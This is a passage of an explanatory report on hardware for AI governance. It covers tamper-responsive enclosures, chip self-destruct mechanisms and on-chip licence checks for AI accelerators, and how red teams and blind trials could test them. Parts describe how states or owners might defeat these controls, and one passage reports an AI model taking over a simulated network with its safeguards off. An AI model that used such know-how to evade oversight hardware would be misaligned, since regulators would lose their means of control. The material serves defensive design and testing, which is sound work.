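A significant backlog is delaying replacement certificates, according to ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, which lists IBM and Utimaco among the vendors still waiting for FIPS 140-3 certification. Utimaco, a German HSM maker, promotes the top level to commercial customers in *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*. The number of current Level 4 devices therefore depends on how quickly these vendors are certified, and a regulator would need to check NIST's database for the latest count.

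### The attack on the IBM 4758

In the best-known attack on a high-end HSM, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed in 2001 that they could extract secret keys from an IBM 4758 running IBM's software for banks. The attack did not involve the module's enclosure. According to Anderson's textbook, IBM had designed the 4758 to withstand funded organisations.

The attackers needed about 20 minutes with the device, one authorised user's permission, a circuit board costing just under $1,000 and about two days of computing. They extracted the keys by combining commands that the software was supposed to accept, without drilling into the case or setting off a sensor. IBM later changed the software.

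The certificates for the 4758 show how a certified product could have such a weakness. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117*, a copy of NIST's record for one model, lists only "Miniboot Layers 0 and 1", the code that starts the device. Cryptsoft's copy of a 1999 certificate for another model is limited to the same code. The banking software ran on top of this code and was outside the scope of both certificates. A buyer who saw only that the 4758 was certified could easily have assumed the certificate covered everything the device did with its keys.

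Both certificates had an overall rating of Level 3. Physical protection was rated Level 3, with extra safeguards against abnormal conditions, and several other areas, including the device's interfaces, were rated Level 4. The Level 4 rating for the interfaces did not guarantee that the banking software would use them safely.

Attacks that use a device's own commands are a serious problem for AI governance, because the owner would be sending the commands and may want to defeat the device. An HSM on an accelerator would have to accept licences, firmware updates and requests for reports. A flexHEG would also accept new rules after it was sold, which makes it more useful but gives an attacker more combinations of commands to try. A better enclosure would not stop these attacks. Finding the flaws that allow them takes open-ended attempts to break the system as well as certification.

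### Certificates and states

NIST warns that conformance to the standard "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". The operator has to decide whether the protection is good enough and accept the remaining risk.

The standard is for sensitive but unclassified information. NIST's examples of likely attackers are hackers, political activists and economic competitors. These are only examples, but they leave out foreign governments, a conspicuous omission for anyone who wants to use the standard in an AI treaty.

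NIST's stated goal is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. But an enclosure would get the same certificate whether it guarded one company's payment keys or thousands of AI chips. The tests were also not designed around AI accelerators.

Certification also leaves out much of the supply chain. NIST says FIPS 140 has no requirements about a module's supply chain or the reliability and ownership of its suppliers, so buyers have to assess these risks themselves. NIST also does not check the product descriptions that vendors supply for its database. The 2025 edition of the underlying international standard adds an annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation, according to ISO/IEC. Even a thorough review of a factory's procedures might miss an employee working for a foreign intelligence service.

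Bellemare treats the manufacturer and its suppliers as possible attackers who might add hidden circuits to a chip. A PUF would not solve this problem, because even though the manufacturer may be unable to predict the key, a hidden circuit could copy it once the device has calculated it. Bellemare proposes publishing the chip's design and using microscope images to check that the finished chip matches it.

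Petrie and Aarne report that nobody has publicly broken into the Level 4 devices from IBM and Private Machines, which have the best enclosures. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the devices would resist a state, because an intelligence agency that found a method would have strong reasons to keep it secret. The vendors also publish little about how their protection works, so outside researchers have less to examine.

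That secrecy may slow an attacker down, but these are commercial products, so a state could buy several, perhaps through a front company, and ruin them one by one until it learned how to get in. Petrie and Aarne doubt that today's best enclosures would stop a state. They also mention rumours that the US government has developed stronger protection in private. If it has, other countries would have no way to judge that protection and little reason to trust it in their own data centres.

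## Bringing that level of protection to AI accelerators

An HSM gives off little heat, exchanges short messages with a server and rarely needs repair. An AI accelerator gives off as much heat as a small room heater, exchanges enormous amounts of data with neighbouring chips, and works in clusters where something fails several times a day. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an early report on flexHEGs, says that engineers could probably adapt existing secure enclosures to GPUs. But it notes that specific designs still needed thermal calculations and warns that a hot GPU could upset the calibration of the tamper sensors.

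### Getting the heat out

A sensing mesh has to sit in an electrical insulator, or its wires would short-circuit. Most insulators, plastics especially, also conduct heat poorly. When heat flows straight through a flat layer, the hot side is warmer than the cold side by

Δ*T* = *P* *t* / (*k* *A*),

where *P* is the power in watts, *t* is the layer's thickness, *A* is its area, and *k* is its thermal conductivity, a measure of how easily heat passes through the material.

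Petrie and Aarne put the heat from one Nvidia B200 at up to 1,200 watts. Suppose a designer places a sensing layer 0.2 millimetres thick between such a chip and its cooler, over an area of 16 square centimetres. An ordinary polymer has a *k* of about 0.3 watts per metre per kelvin, so the difference is

1,200 × 0.0002 / (0.3 × 0.0016) = 500 K,

or 500 degrees Celsius. The chip would fail long before it got that hot. A polymer with a *k* of 5, which would need a filling of heat-conducting particles, brings the difference down to 30 degrees. For an HSM that used 25 watts, even the ordinary polymer would add only about 10 degrees.

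Thirty degrees is still a lot. If the chip has to stay below 85°C and the coolant arrives at 40°C, the temperature difference across the whole cooling system can be at most 45 degrees, and the sensing layer accounts for two-thirds of that. The operator could chill the coolant further or run the chip more slowly, but both cost money.

Metal walls conduct heat far better. Petrie and colleagues calculated that a copper wall two centimetres thick would add 42 degrees for a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres. At 1,200 watts, the same wall would add about 73 degrees. These figures exclude the insulating layer that a mesh would also need.

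The other option is to put the cooler inside the barrier with the chip. The barrier can then be thick, but the heat still has to get out. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the coolant pipes through the wall, perhaps with a protective layer that lets liquid through. The enclosure could instead have its own closed loop of liquid, which would transfer its heat to the building's coolant at the wall. Air cooling is harder to combine with a sealed box. Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing the air through metal-coated foam that has no straight path for a tool, and using radio waves to check that nobody has changed the foam's shape.

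A closed loop seems the best fit for the newest racks, which already use liquid cooling. It keeps the enclosure wall almost unbroken, but technicians have to open the enclosure to reach the pumps and joints inside.

### Fast links through the wall

Each cable that enters the enclosure needs an opening, and an attacker can tap the part of the cable that is outside. The data therefore has to leave the enclosure in encrypted form. This is easy for an HSM that is only checking PINs. An accelerator sends and receives so much data that encrypting it takes a noticeable share of the chip's resources. Petrie and Aarne made rough estimates for an H100, assuming about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte:

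| Connection | Data per second | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, which leads to the CPU and the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |
| NVLink, which joins GPUs to one another | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| The GPU's own memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |

Which rows apply depends on where the barrier is. The H100's memory is in the same package as the processor, so a barrier around the whole package keeps that traffic inside, and only the first two connections need encryption. Dedicated circuits would reduce the overhead of encryption. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack encrypts its NVLink traffic, which suggests that Nvidia now considers this overhead acceptable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI models from theft, calls for a similar arrangement, in which data stays encrypted until it is inside the accelerator,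 and the accelerator encrypts it again before the host computer can read it.

A flexHEG's guarantee processor also needs access to this traffic to check it. Petrie and Aarne prefer to make the processor an "interlock", a component on the only path into the accelerator. An interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so its designers need few of the chipmaker's secrets, and one design could suit several types of accelerator. But an interlock has to keep up with the accelerator, and it may need replacing when the next generation is faster. Ansari considers it an open question how much performance would be lost by passing all the data through one processor, and the encryption estimates answer only part of that question.

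For existing hardware, Petrie and Aarne suggest turning the network card into the interlock. Network cards already handle up to 100 gigabytes per second, many can encrypt data, and data centres can buy them from companies other than the accelerator's maker. However, the network card sits between servers and the wider network, so data that stays on NVLink within a rack would not pass through it. The card might still be able to read the accelerator's memory directly.

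Encryption also makes each enclosure's security depend on the others'. In AI work, one chip often sends the same data to many others, so Petrie and Aarne give each sender one key, which it shares with all its approved recipients. An attacker who breaks into one enclosure gets the keys of every chip that was sending to it, and can read or imitate those chips' transmissions. Having each sender occasionally sign with its private key would make imitation harder.

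### Repairs and the size of the enclosure

Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours, according to its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models. Some were due to planned maintenance or software faults, so the number of GPUs that needed replacing was far lower than 466. Even so, a cluster of this size needs regular repairs, and each repair inside an enclosure requires either opening it or discarding its contents.

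This happens more often in larger enclosures. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, independently of one another, an enclosure with *n* accelerators has a 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> chance of getting through the year without a failure. The table uses the layout of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

| Barrier around | Accelerators exposed by one break-in | Chance of a year without a failed accelerator | Attack surface | Fitting it to existing hardware |
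|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chip | 1 | 95% | Smallest | Very hard, as it has to fit between chip and cooler |
| A board | 2 | 90% | Small, but with many fast links to protect | Hard, as each type of board needs its own design |
| A tray | 4 | 81% | Larger, with pipes and power cables | Easier, as trays have standard dimensions |
| A rack | 72 | 2.5% | Largest of the four | Easiest of the four |

A barrier around the chip can be added early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need an ion-beam machine to change the chip's logic. The main drawback is that it depends on the chipmaker. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding integrated protection to all leading designs might take one to four years. Other companies could develop a tray or rack enclosure without waiting for a new chip.

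If the enclosure is added after manufacture, someone could divert chips before they reach the company that fits it. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing each accelerator with one particular security processor, so that a diverted chip would not run without that processor. Pairing requires changing the accelerator, which gives up part of the advantage of working without the chipmaker.

If each accelerator is sealed separately, the operator can simply replace a failed unit, much as it does now. A sealed rack would need built-in spares. At a 5% annual failure rate, about ten of its 72 accelerators would fail within three years, so the owner would have to buy around 14% more than it needed or accept a gradual loss of computing capacity. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners might tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong support from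 the top. Spares alone would take up most of that 20%. Spares would also work better in Nvidia's racks, where all the GPUs connect through central switches, so the rest can carry on when one fails. Google's AI chips connect in a grid, where a failed chip blocks routes between its neighbours.

A sealed server is at least possible. *Private Machines*, a partner listing by the software company HashiCorp, describes the partner's ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server certified at Level 4 of FIPS 140-2. The listing is promotional, and a general-purpose server is much easier to cool than a tray with four AI accelerators. But it suggests that the sensors can cover something larger than an HSM card.

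The building itself could also serve as the barrier. A talk called *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending confidential computing across a whole data centre and adding physical security that outsiders can check, such as tamper-evident cameras. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on risks from advanced AI, proposes combining cheap enclosures, sensors, signal jamming, guards and surprise inspections. The materials would cost an estimated less than 1% of the cluster's price, though that estimate comes from a three-week research sprint. The defences also have a narrower aim than a flexHEG. They are meant to stop a cluster from secretly sending out more than a few kilobits per second, and they would not disable chips that someone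 tampered with.

A building alone is a poor barrier for enforcement against the owner, who controls the doors. Chip-sized or tray-sized enclosures keep working after the inspectors leave. Petrie and Aarne favour nesting them, so that the larger enclosure makes it hard to bring tools near the smaller one. A tray looks like the most practical place to start. It holds few enough accelerators that the owner can replace it as a unit, it has room for a cooler inside, and a third party could design it. Designers could later add chip-scale protection inside the tray.

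### Sensing a break-in by radio

A mesh that covers a whole tray is large and has to leave room for pipes and cables. Radio sensing avoids much of this problem because it needs only two antennas. The device raises an alarm if the signal between them differs by more than a set threshold from a measurement made before anyone could have tampered with the device.

Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested this method on a working desktop computer in a case 43 centimetres wide and deep. They drilled 250 holes in the lid, and a robot pushed a 0.3-millimetre-thick metal needle 20 millimetres into each. They also put a circuit board with 64 small reflectors inside the case. Software can switch each reflector between two states, which changes how the radio waves bounce.

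With a radio band 7 gigahertz wide, the system detected the needle at all 250 positions, but a band that wide overlaps with frequencies that governments have set aside for other users. With a band of only 20 megahertz and the reflectors in one fixed arrangement, the system missed the needle 77% of the time at one frequency. Other random arrangements at that frequency missed it between 36% and 70% of the time. The researchers could find a good arrangement without testing it against needles by choosing one in which the waves nearly cancelled out at the receiver, because a small disturbance then stands out.

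Moving parts caused more trouble. A running fan changes the radio signal, so the system has to tell a fan from a needle. The researchers compared random arrangements of the reflectors with one they had tuned to reduce the fan's effect, again with the 20-megahertz band:

| Reflectors | Fan | Threshold | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
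| Random | On | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Reset with fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned | On | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned | On | Reset with fan on | 0% | 23% |

Tuning the reflectors nearly removed the fan's effect, which is an advance. However, the researchers set each threshold at the largest deviation they had measured without a needle, so the false-alarm rate for those same conditions had to be zero. The 2.4% rate is per measurement, so a device that measured once a second would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day unless it required several readings to agree. Waiting for more readings would give an attacker more time.

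The reflectors also help against an attacker who tries to fool the sensor. An attacker with an exact copy of the computer could work out how a needle would change the signal and transmit a second signal to cancel the change. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues simulated this attack and found that it worked when the attacker knew the reflectors' setting. When the setting was secret and the band was 320 megahertz wide, fewer than 10% of insertions escaped detection. The researchers have not yet combined this defence with the tuning that deals with the fan. That tuning looks for a single good setting, while a secret setting has to be chosen from many.

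The experimental system was far from ready for use in a product. The robot used existing holes, so the experiment did not test drilling. The measuring instrument and the reflectors' controller were outside the case, where a real attacker could reach them. The researchers have not yet reported how well the system works over months of changing temperature, humidity and wear. An AI server would add hotter surfaces and moving coolant. Even a 20% miss rate is high when an attacker may need only one hole. For now, radio is better suited to supporting a mesh than to replacing it.

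At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to build enclosures specifically for AI hardware. It says its product prevents changes to AI chips at the scale of nanometres, and so stops attackers from stealing models or switching off governance features. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a paper on monitoring data centres, cites the company under the name Happel, but the reference is to TamperSec's own website. A regulator would want to see outside attackers try to defeat the product before relying on the vendor's claims about it.

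### Disabling a chip

Disabling an accelerator is harder than erasing an HSM's key, because the tamper response has to permanently damage the circuits. It has to finish before the attacker can interrupt it, work while the device is unplugged, and leave damage that nobody can repair cheaply.

David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, co-authored the 2024 flexHEG report. In *flexHEG*, he says the aim is that a chip someone slices open "should fail bricked", with no usable data and no computing power. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to achieve this.

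**Stored charge.** Capacitors charge during normal operation and, when the sensors detect an intrusion, release a voltage high enough to destroy critical parts of the chip. This needs only simple additions around the chip, so it could suit existing accelerators. But the capacitors and their connections are outside the chip, where an attacker who gets past the sensors can try to isolate them. A designer would also have to show that the surge destroys the critical parts in every unit.

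**Antifuses.** An antifuse makes a permanent electrical connection when it is set, whereas an ordinary fuse breaks one when it blows. A chipmaker could scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through the accelerator and design its arithmetic circuits to stop working once they are set. An attacker would then have to repair many tiny connections deep inside the chip. Petrie and colleagues ask whether an automated ion-beam machine could do this quickly, and the question is still open. Antifuses must be designed into the chip, so they cannot protect accelerators already in use.

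**Reactive materials.** A material in the chip's package releases enough heat to destroy the chip. The method needs no change to the chip's circuits, and it leaves no doubt that the chip no longer works. But it complicates manufacturing, and a poor design could injure someone. A data-centre operator would have to accept thousands of these devices near staff and expensive equipment.

Antifuses look like the best long-term choice because the damage is inside the chip and endangers nobody. Stored charge is more realistic for the next few years. Davidad would combine methods, burying fuses between layers that also generate the keys for the chip's memory, so that cutting down to the fuses would destroy the keys.

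A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, described tests of a self-destruct mechanism for GPUs. The speakers suggested that manufacturers could pack valuable chips with a tamper sensor and such a mechanism at the factory. This would protect chips in transit, when smugglers and intelligence agencies have good opportunities to reach them. But the sensors would have to distinguish an attack from rough handling, a cold aircraft hold or a customs inspection.

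### What a false alarm costs

Suppose each enclosure has a 0.1% chance per year of destroying its chip by mistake. An owner with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 a year. At $30,000 per chip, that is $3 million, which is small compared with the fleet's $3 billion value. If 5% of the chips already fail each year for other reasons, false alarms would raise the annual losses from 5,000 chips to about 5,100.

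The average does not show whether false alarms happen together. A single event, such as a cooling failure or an earthquake, could trigger all the sensors that detect heat or vibration. If one failed pump overheated a hall of 10,000 chips and every enclosure responded, the owner would lose $300 million of hardware in a few minutes. An enemy who learned how to cause such an event could destroy the hardware deliberately. Petrie and colleagues therefore require designs to resist large-scale malicious triggering and to have a tolerable rate of false alarms.

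Larger enclosures would not lose more chips on average if each one had the same 0.1% yearly rate of false triggers. The 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks, and between one and two racks a year would trigger by mistake, each losing 72 chips. But a rack has more sensors than a single chip and more people working around it, so it would be harder to keep the rate that low.

False alarms also give a dishonest owner an excuse. Suppose that ten of the 100,000 chips destroy themselves each year because someone tampered with them. Only ten of 110 alarms, or 9%, would be genuine. An owner who was secretly learning to open enclosures could lose several chips a month and blame faulty sensors. Inspectors would need to collect and examine the dead units, and the enclosure would need to record which sensor reacted.

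A designer could match the response to the strength of the tamper signal. A weak signal might lock the chip until someone authorised had examined it, while a clear one, such as a cut mesh, would destroy the chip at once. Honest owners would lose fewer chips. But an attacker would try to produce only weak signals, so the lock would have to withstand someone who already had a tool inside the enclosure.

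### Thousands of locks on one chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes that the manufacturer enforce an operating licence by building thousands of small, independent checks into the chip, rather than relying on a single heavily protected one. Each check, which Petrie calls a security block, would control a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or sending data in the right direction.

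The licences work like those in the version of Petrie's firmware design where the regulator signs a new random number after each start-up. Here, every block generates its own number and needs its own licence, which it checks against a public key built into its wiring. Each block also keeps its own allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The operation that the block controls does not work until a valid licence adds to this allowance.

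The security comes from the number of blocks, because an attacker has to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits they control. Usually an attacker needs only one weak point. If a laboratory could edit a block with a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, the chip would have a 37% chance of still working after 1,000 edits and about a 0.005% chance after 10,000. Petrie adds that the features on advanced chips are smaller than the most common ion-beam machines can resolve, although finer and more expensive machines exist. An attacker using voltage disturbances would have to disrupt the checks in thousands of separate circuits, and the blocks could run those checks at random times so that no single disturbance affected them all.

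However, an attacker may not need the whole chip. Manufacturers already sell GPUs with some faulty units switched off, so a chip with a few ruined sections can still be useful. Petrie proposes having auditors check that several blocks control every path through the chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many blocks to free even one section.

The blocks take up little room. Petrie estimates that a compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need

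10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is too few. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that resisting physical attacks takes extra space, power and design effort. A block might need detectors for voltage disturbances, circuits that always take the same time to run, and random masking, which hides a secret from someone who measures the chip's power use. Petrie's figures support the objection, since the signature circuit leaves only about 4,000 transistors for everything else. But the main version of the block stores no secret, because it checks signatures with a public key, so it has little need for masking. It would still need protection against voltage disturbances.

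Even much larger blocks might take up an acceptable share of the chip. If each one grew tenfold to 400,000 transistors, 10,000 of them would take up 5% of an H100, which is probably more than a chipmaker would willingly give up, but 1,000 would take up only 0.5%. Ansari's objection is therefore a good reason to expect fewer or larger blocks, but it does not rule out the design.

Copying a block thousands of times does not help if all the copies share a flaw. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key or found a mistake in the signature circuit could unlock every block on every chip. Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip. Some blocks could use signatures that quantum computers are not expected to break, and others could use a counter instead of random numbers.

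One variant uses no cryptography. The block and the regulator share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence has to reveal 50 of them, which the block picks at random. Five years of monthly licences, plus some extras, would come to about 100 licences and reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half of the total. An attacker who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which takes roughly 2<sup>25</sup> attempts, or 34 million. If the block waits one second between attempts, guessing takes about a year. This variant does store a secret, so Ansari's concern about leaks applies to it fully.

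Issuing the licences would be a large job too. A fleet of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need a billion signatures for every renewal. One signing device producing 10,000 a second would take about 28 hours, so a regulator that renewed licences daily would need more than one. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, which would also give a data centre time to restore a broken connection.

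Reliability could be a bigger obstacle. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing per year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have a failed block within a year. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, that is 1,000 chips, ten times as many as the false alarms in the earlier example would destroy. The failures would do less harm if the chip could work around a dead block, but an attacker could use the same workaround.

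Petrie's main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of at least 10,000 chips by a secret non-state project with a budget of $1 billion. If the project spent its whole budget unlocking 10,000 chips, it would pay $100,000 for each, more than three times the $30,000 price used above. For 100,000 chips, the cost would fall to $10,000 each. Petrie's more ambitious case is a state that attacks openly. Such a state might have been able to tamper with the design before manufacture, so auditors would have to take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved layout.

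Security blocks can enforce a licence without needing a battery or a self-destruct mechanism, and without making the chip harder to cool. They do not stop an attacker from reading a model out of the chip's memory or stealing the key that signs its reports. An enclosure can protect the licence check, the model and the key, but an attacker who gets through it may find only one licence check to defeat. Ansari prefers an enclosure with a guarantee processor for international verification, because designers can concentrate their defences in one place. For enforcement against a state, blocks and enclosures would be stronger together, because the attacker would have to open each enclosure without destroying the chip and would still face thousands of blocks inside. Petrie includes enclosures among the possible defences for the blocks.

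## Red-teaming and other adversarial tests

Most of these enclosures and security blocks exist only as designs. Finding out whether one works requires building it and trying to break it. How strongly a failed attack counts as evidence of security depends on who the attackers were, what resources they had and how long they tried.

### Four kinds of test

A server tray in a tamper-responsive box might contain a chip that checks an operating licence. An accredited laboratory could certify the tray against a fixed list of requirements, as in FIPS 140-3. Its staff would open the cover, confirm that the box erased its keys, and then test the remaining requirements. However, the 2001 attack on the IBM 4758 succeeded through banking software that its certification did not cover.

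Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, also rates the effort an attack takes. At its more demanding levels, specialists in a licensed laboratory look for weaknesses in the product. They score each successful attack on the time, skill, equipment, inside knowledge and access to samples it requires. The product passes if no successful attack scores below the level its maker has chosen. For smartcards, they score developing an attack separately from repeating it. These two scores roughly match the fixed cost and the cost per device that determine whether an attack on AI chips is worthwhile, so the smartcard method may be the best existing model for rating such attacks.

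A bug bounty pays anyone who reports a genuine flaw within its rules. A public prize is similar, but usually has one target and a deadline. In both, attackers choose whether to take part and how hard to try.

A red team starts from a goal, such as running the tray for a month without a licence and without inspectors noticing. It can combine methods. For example, one member might look for a firmware flaw while another poses as a repair technician.

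| Test | Who attacks | What they are given | What they measure | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | An accredited laboratory | Samples and the maker's documents | Whether the device meets each item on a list | The device meets the list |
| Laboratory evaluation | Specialists in a licensed laboratory | Samples, design documents and often source code | The effort each successful attack takes | The specialists found no attack easier than the chosen level |
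| Bounty or prize | Anyone who accepts the rules | Usually a product already on sale | Whether a report is genuine, and how serious the flaw is | Nobody has earned the reward, perhaps because few people tried |
| Red-teaming | A chosen team | Whatever the assumed attacker would have | Whether the team reaches its goal, at what cost, and who notices | This team failed with this budget |

The attacks that Petrie and Aarne expect against a flexHEG show why testing should be open-ended. They list firmware flaws, loopholes in the rules the device enforces, physical tampering, planted backdoors, secret changes to the wiring between clusters, and theft of the keys that authorise devices. The last two do not involve breaking the device, so even a perfect test of the device would miss them.

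### Testing firmware

Chips of one model run the same code and share its flaws, so testers don't need to estimate a success rate. They need to confirm that the chip rejects old licences, licences for other chips and outdated firmware, and that an interrupted update leaves it locked rather than open. Testers should have the source code, because a state would probably obtain it and because testing without it mostly measures how long the code takes to decipher.

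The security company NCC Group (2023) published a review of this kind for Microsoft, covering open-source code for Caliptra, a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their processors. The reviewers consulted the hardware design where they needed it to understand the code, but the hardware was not formally in scope. A review of a governance feature should formally include the hardware, given the electrical attacks on secure boot.

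AI has made attacks on software much cheaper. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a hardened simulated company network for a median of $168. The model's safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and the model had some extra access at the start. Defenders can use similar models to prove that code is safe. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries.

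Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input within the proof's stated limits, whereas a tester can try only some of them. Firmware suits formal verification because it is fairly small and changes less often than ordinary software. Petrie and Aarne cite evidence that Nvidia has formally verified the security logic on some of its GPUs' small control processors.

But a proof about code assumes that the processor runs the code correctly, and those electrical attacks break that assumption. The engineers may also have left a requirement out of the proof. For example, code proven to accept only genuine signatures can still accept the same licence twice if the specification doesn't forbid it.

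AI can also help test circuits before anyone manufactures them. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to examine one module of an open-source Nvidia accelerator design. The module passes on requests to change the accelerator's settings. In simulation, the system sent it 31 requests with nothing to show they were authorized. Thirty reached the units behind the module, and the other went to an unused address. The module does not check whether the sender is authorized. Hasan and colleagues do not claim that any finished product is vulnerable, because another part of the chip could do this check. Finding out would require testing the whole chip.

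A flexHEG's guarantee processor might have to decide whether a workload is permitted, so Petrie and Aarne also want red teams to try to disguise forbidden workloads. They point out that an overt adversary could keep altering a workload until the processor accepted it. A covert adversary has to be more careful, because inspectors could run an improved checker on old logs and discover past cheating. A red team playing the overt adversary should therefore get unlimited attempts, while one playing the covert adversary should lose if a later version of the checker exposes it.

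### Blind trials for tamper evidence

With a seal or a tamper-evident enclosure, the main question is whether inspectors notice that someone has opened it. A blind trial can measure this:

1. A regulator fits the seals to a batch of devices, using the normal procedure.
2. A red team opens some of the devices, makes a change and hides the damage as well as it can. It handles the rest in the same way but leaves their seals alone, so that stray scratches do not give the answer away.
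3. Somebody outside both teams mixes the devices and keeps the list of which is which.
4. Inspectors examine them with their usual tools, in their usual time, and label each one as altered or untouched.

The test needs untouched devices because otherwise an inspector who labelled everything as altered would get a perfect score. Few of the Los Alamos attacks on seals went through a test this strict.

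Suppose the inspectors catch all 30 altered devices in a trial. If they really miss a fraction *q* of altered devices, the chance of a perfect score is

(1 − *q*)<sup>30</sup>.

For *q* = 10%, this is about 4%, so a perfect score rules out miss rates of 10% or more with 95% confidence. It does not rule out 9%, which would produce a perfect score about 6% of the time. In larger trials, a perfect score rules out miss rates above about three divided by the number of altered devices.

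| Altered devices, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single miss among the 30 would raise the limit from about 10% to 15%.

Whether a 10% miss rate is acceptable depends on the rule. In the earlier example of 300 random inspections, it would lower the chance of catching at least one altered device only from 95% to about 94%. A trial with 30 altered devices is therefore large enough to show that occasional misses will not make this kind of sampling ineffective. The trial is less reassuring when a single altered device is enough to cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

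These figures apply only to the attacks the red team tried. If the team used three methods on ten devices each and the inspectors caught every device, the result would still be consistent with a miss rate of 26% for any one method. A method that nobody tried might fool the inspectors every time. Testing more devices with the same methods would not reveal it, but a second red team with different skills might.

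Measuring the false-alarm rate takes a larger trial than measuring the miss rate, because most devices in a real data centre will be untouched. If inspectors raise no false alarms on 30 untouched devices, their false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. In a data centre with 300 untouched devices, that would mean up to 30 false accusations. If the trial instead includes 300 untouched devices and inspectors raise no false alarms, the plausible maximum falls to about three false accusations.

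Inspectors also tend to look harder when they know they are being tested. In a trial where half the devices are altered, they soon learn to expect altered devices, whereas in routine work they might go years without finding one. A regulator could get more realistic results by adding altered devices to routine inspections without telling the inspectors.

### Counting the cost of breaking a tamper response

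Testers of an enclosure that disables its accelerator when it detects tampering need to know how often an attacker gets in with the accelerator still working, and how much each success costs. Finding out requires destroying many enclosures. The testers could use faulty or obsolete chips in place of most of the accelerators, provided they can tell whether the tamper response would have destroyed a working one.

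Imagine that a red team attacks 20 enclosures and fails every time. At 95% confidence, its true success rate is below 14%. Using the same illustrative prices as before, $5,000 for each attempt and $30,000 for each ruined accelerator, a success would cost at least

(5,000 + 0.86 × 30,000) / 0.14 = $220,000.

That is more than twice the $100,000 that a freed chip was worth to the state in the earlier example. Even 20 attempts can therefore provide useful evidence about cost, though again only for the methods and equipment the team had.

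Attackers get better with practice, so an average over all attempts can overstate the cost of later successes. If the team failed 15 times and then succeeded in four of its last five attempts, its success rate would be 20%, and each success would cost $145,000. At the success rate of the last five attempts, each success would cost $13,750. A state with thousands of enclosures to open would care about the second figure. The testers should report their attempts in order, along with the time and money they spent before the first success.

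The makers also have to show that the enclosures rarely destroy honest owners' chips. To establish a false-alarm rate below 0.1% a year with 95% confidence, they would need to run about 3,000 enclosures for a year without a false alarm. The test enclosures could contain cheap heaters instead of accelerators, but the test would still be slow.

The closest thing to a published test on a GPU is a BSides Las Vegas conference session, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025). It reported eight trials of physically destroying a chip, using an older Nvidia data-centre GPU. Four trials destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three were ineffective or had unclear results. The speaker's recommended arrangement worked in the only trial listed for it, but one success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. The trials show that a chip can be destroyed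 on command, which is the easier part of a tamper response. They did not test whether a tamper sensor could trigger the mechanism or whether an attacker could stop it.

### What has been proposed and what has been done

In January 2024, CNAS proposed that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, run red-teaming and bug bounties. The public prize CNAS suggested was a sensible place to start, since the chips were already on sale and the prize would have cost little. Almost three years later, there is no clear public sign that the government has set up any of this.

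The gap that the prize was meant to fill has closed slowly. Reuel and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how secure trusted execution environments were on AI accelerators, because there had been so little independent testing. O'Gara and colleagues likewise left the security of existing meters, counters and protected memory as a question for future research. The record of ordinary processors gives reason to expect flaws. Reuel and colleagues note that independent tests of trusted execution on CPUs had found numerous potential vulnerabilities. Intel was still issuing bulletins in April 2026, including one on the potential disclosure of keys from SGX, one of its versions of trusted execution.

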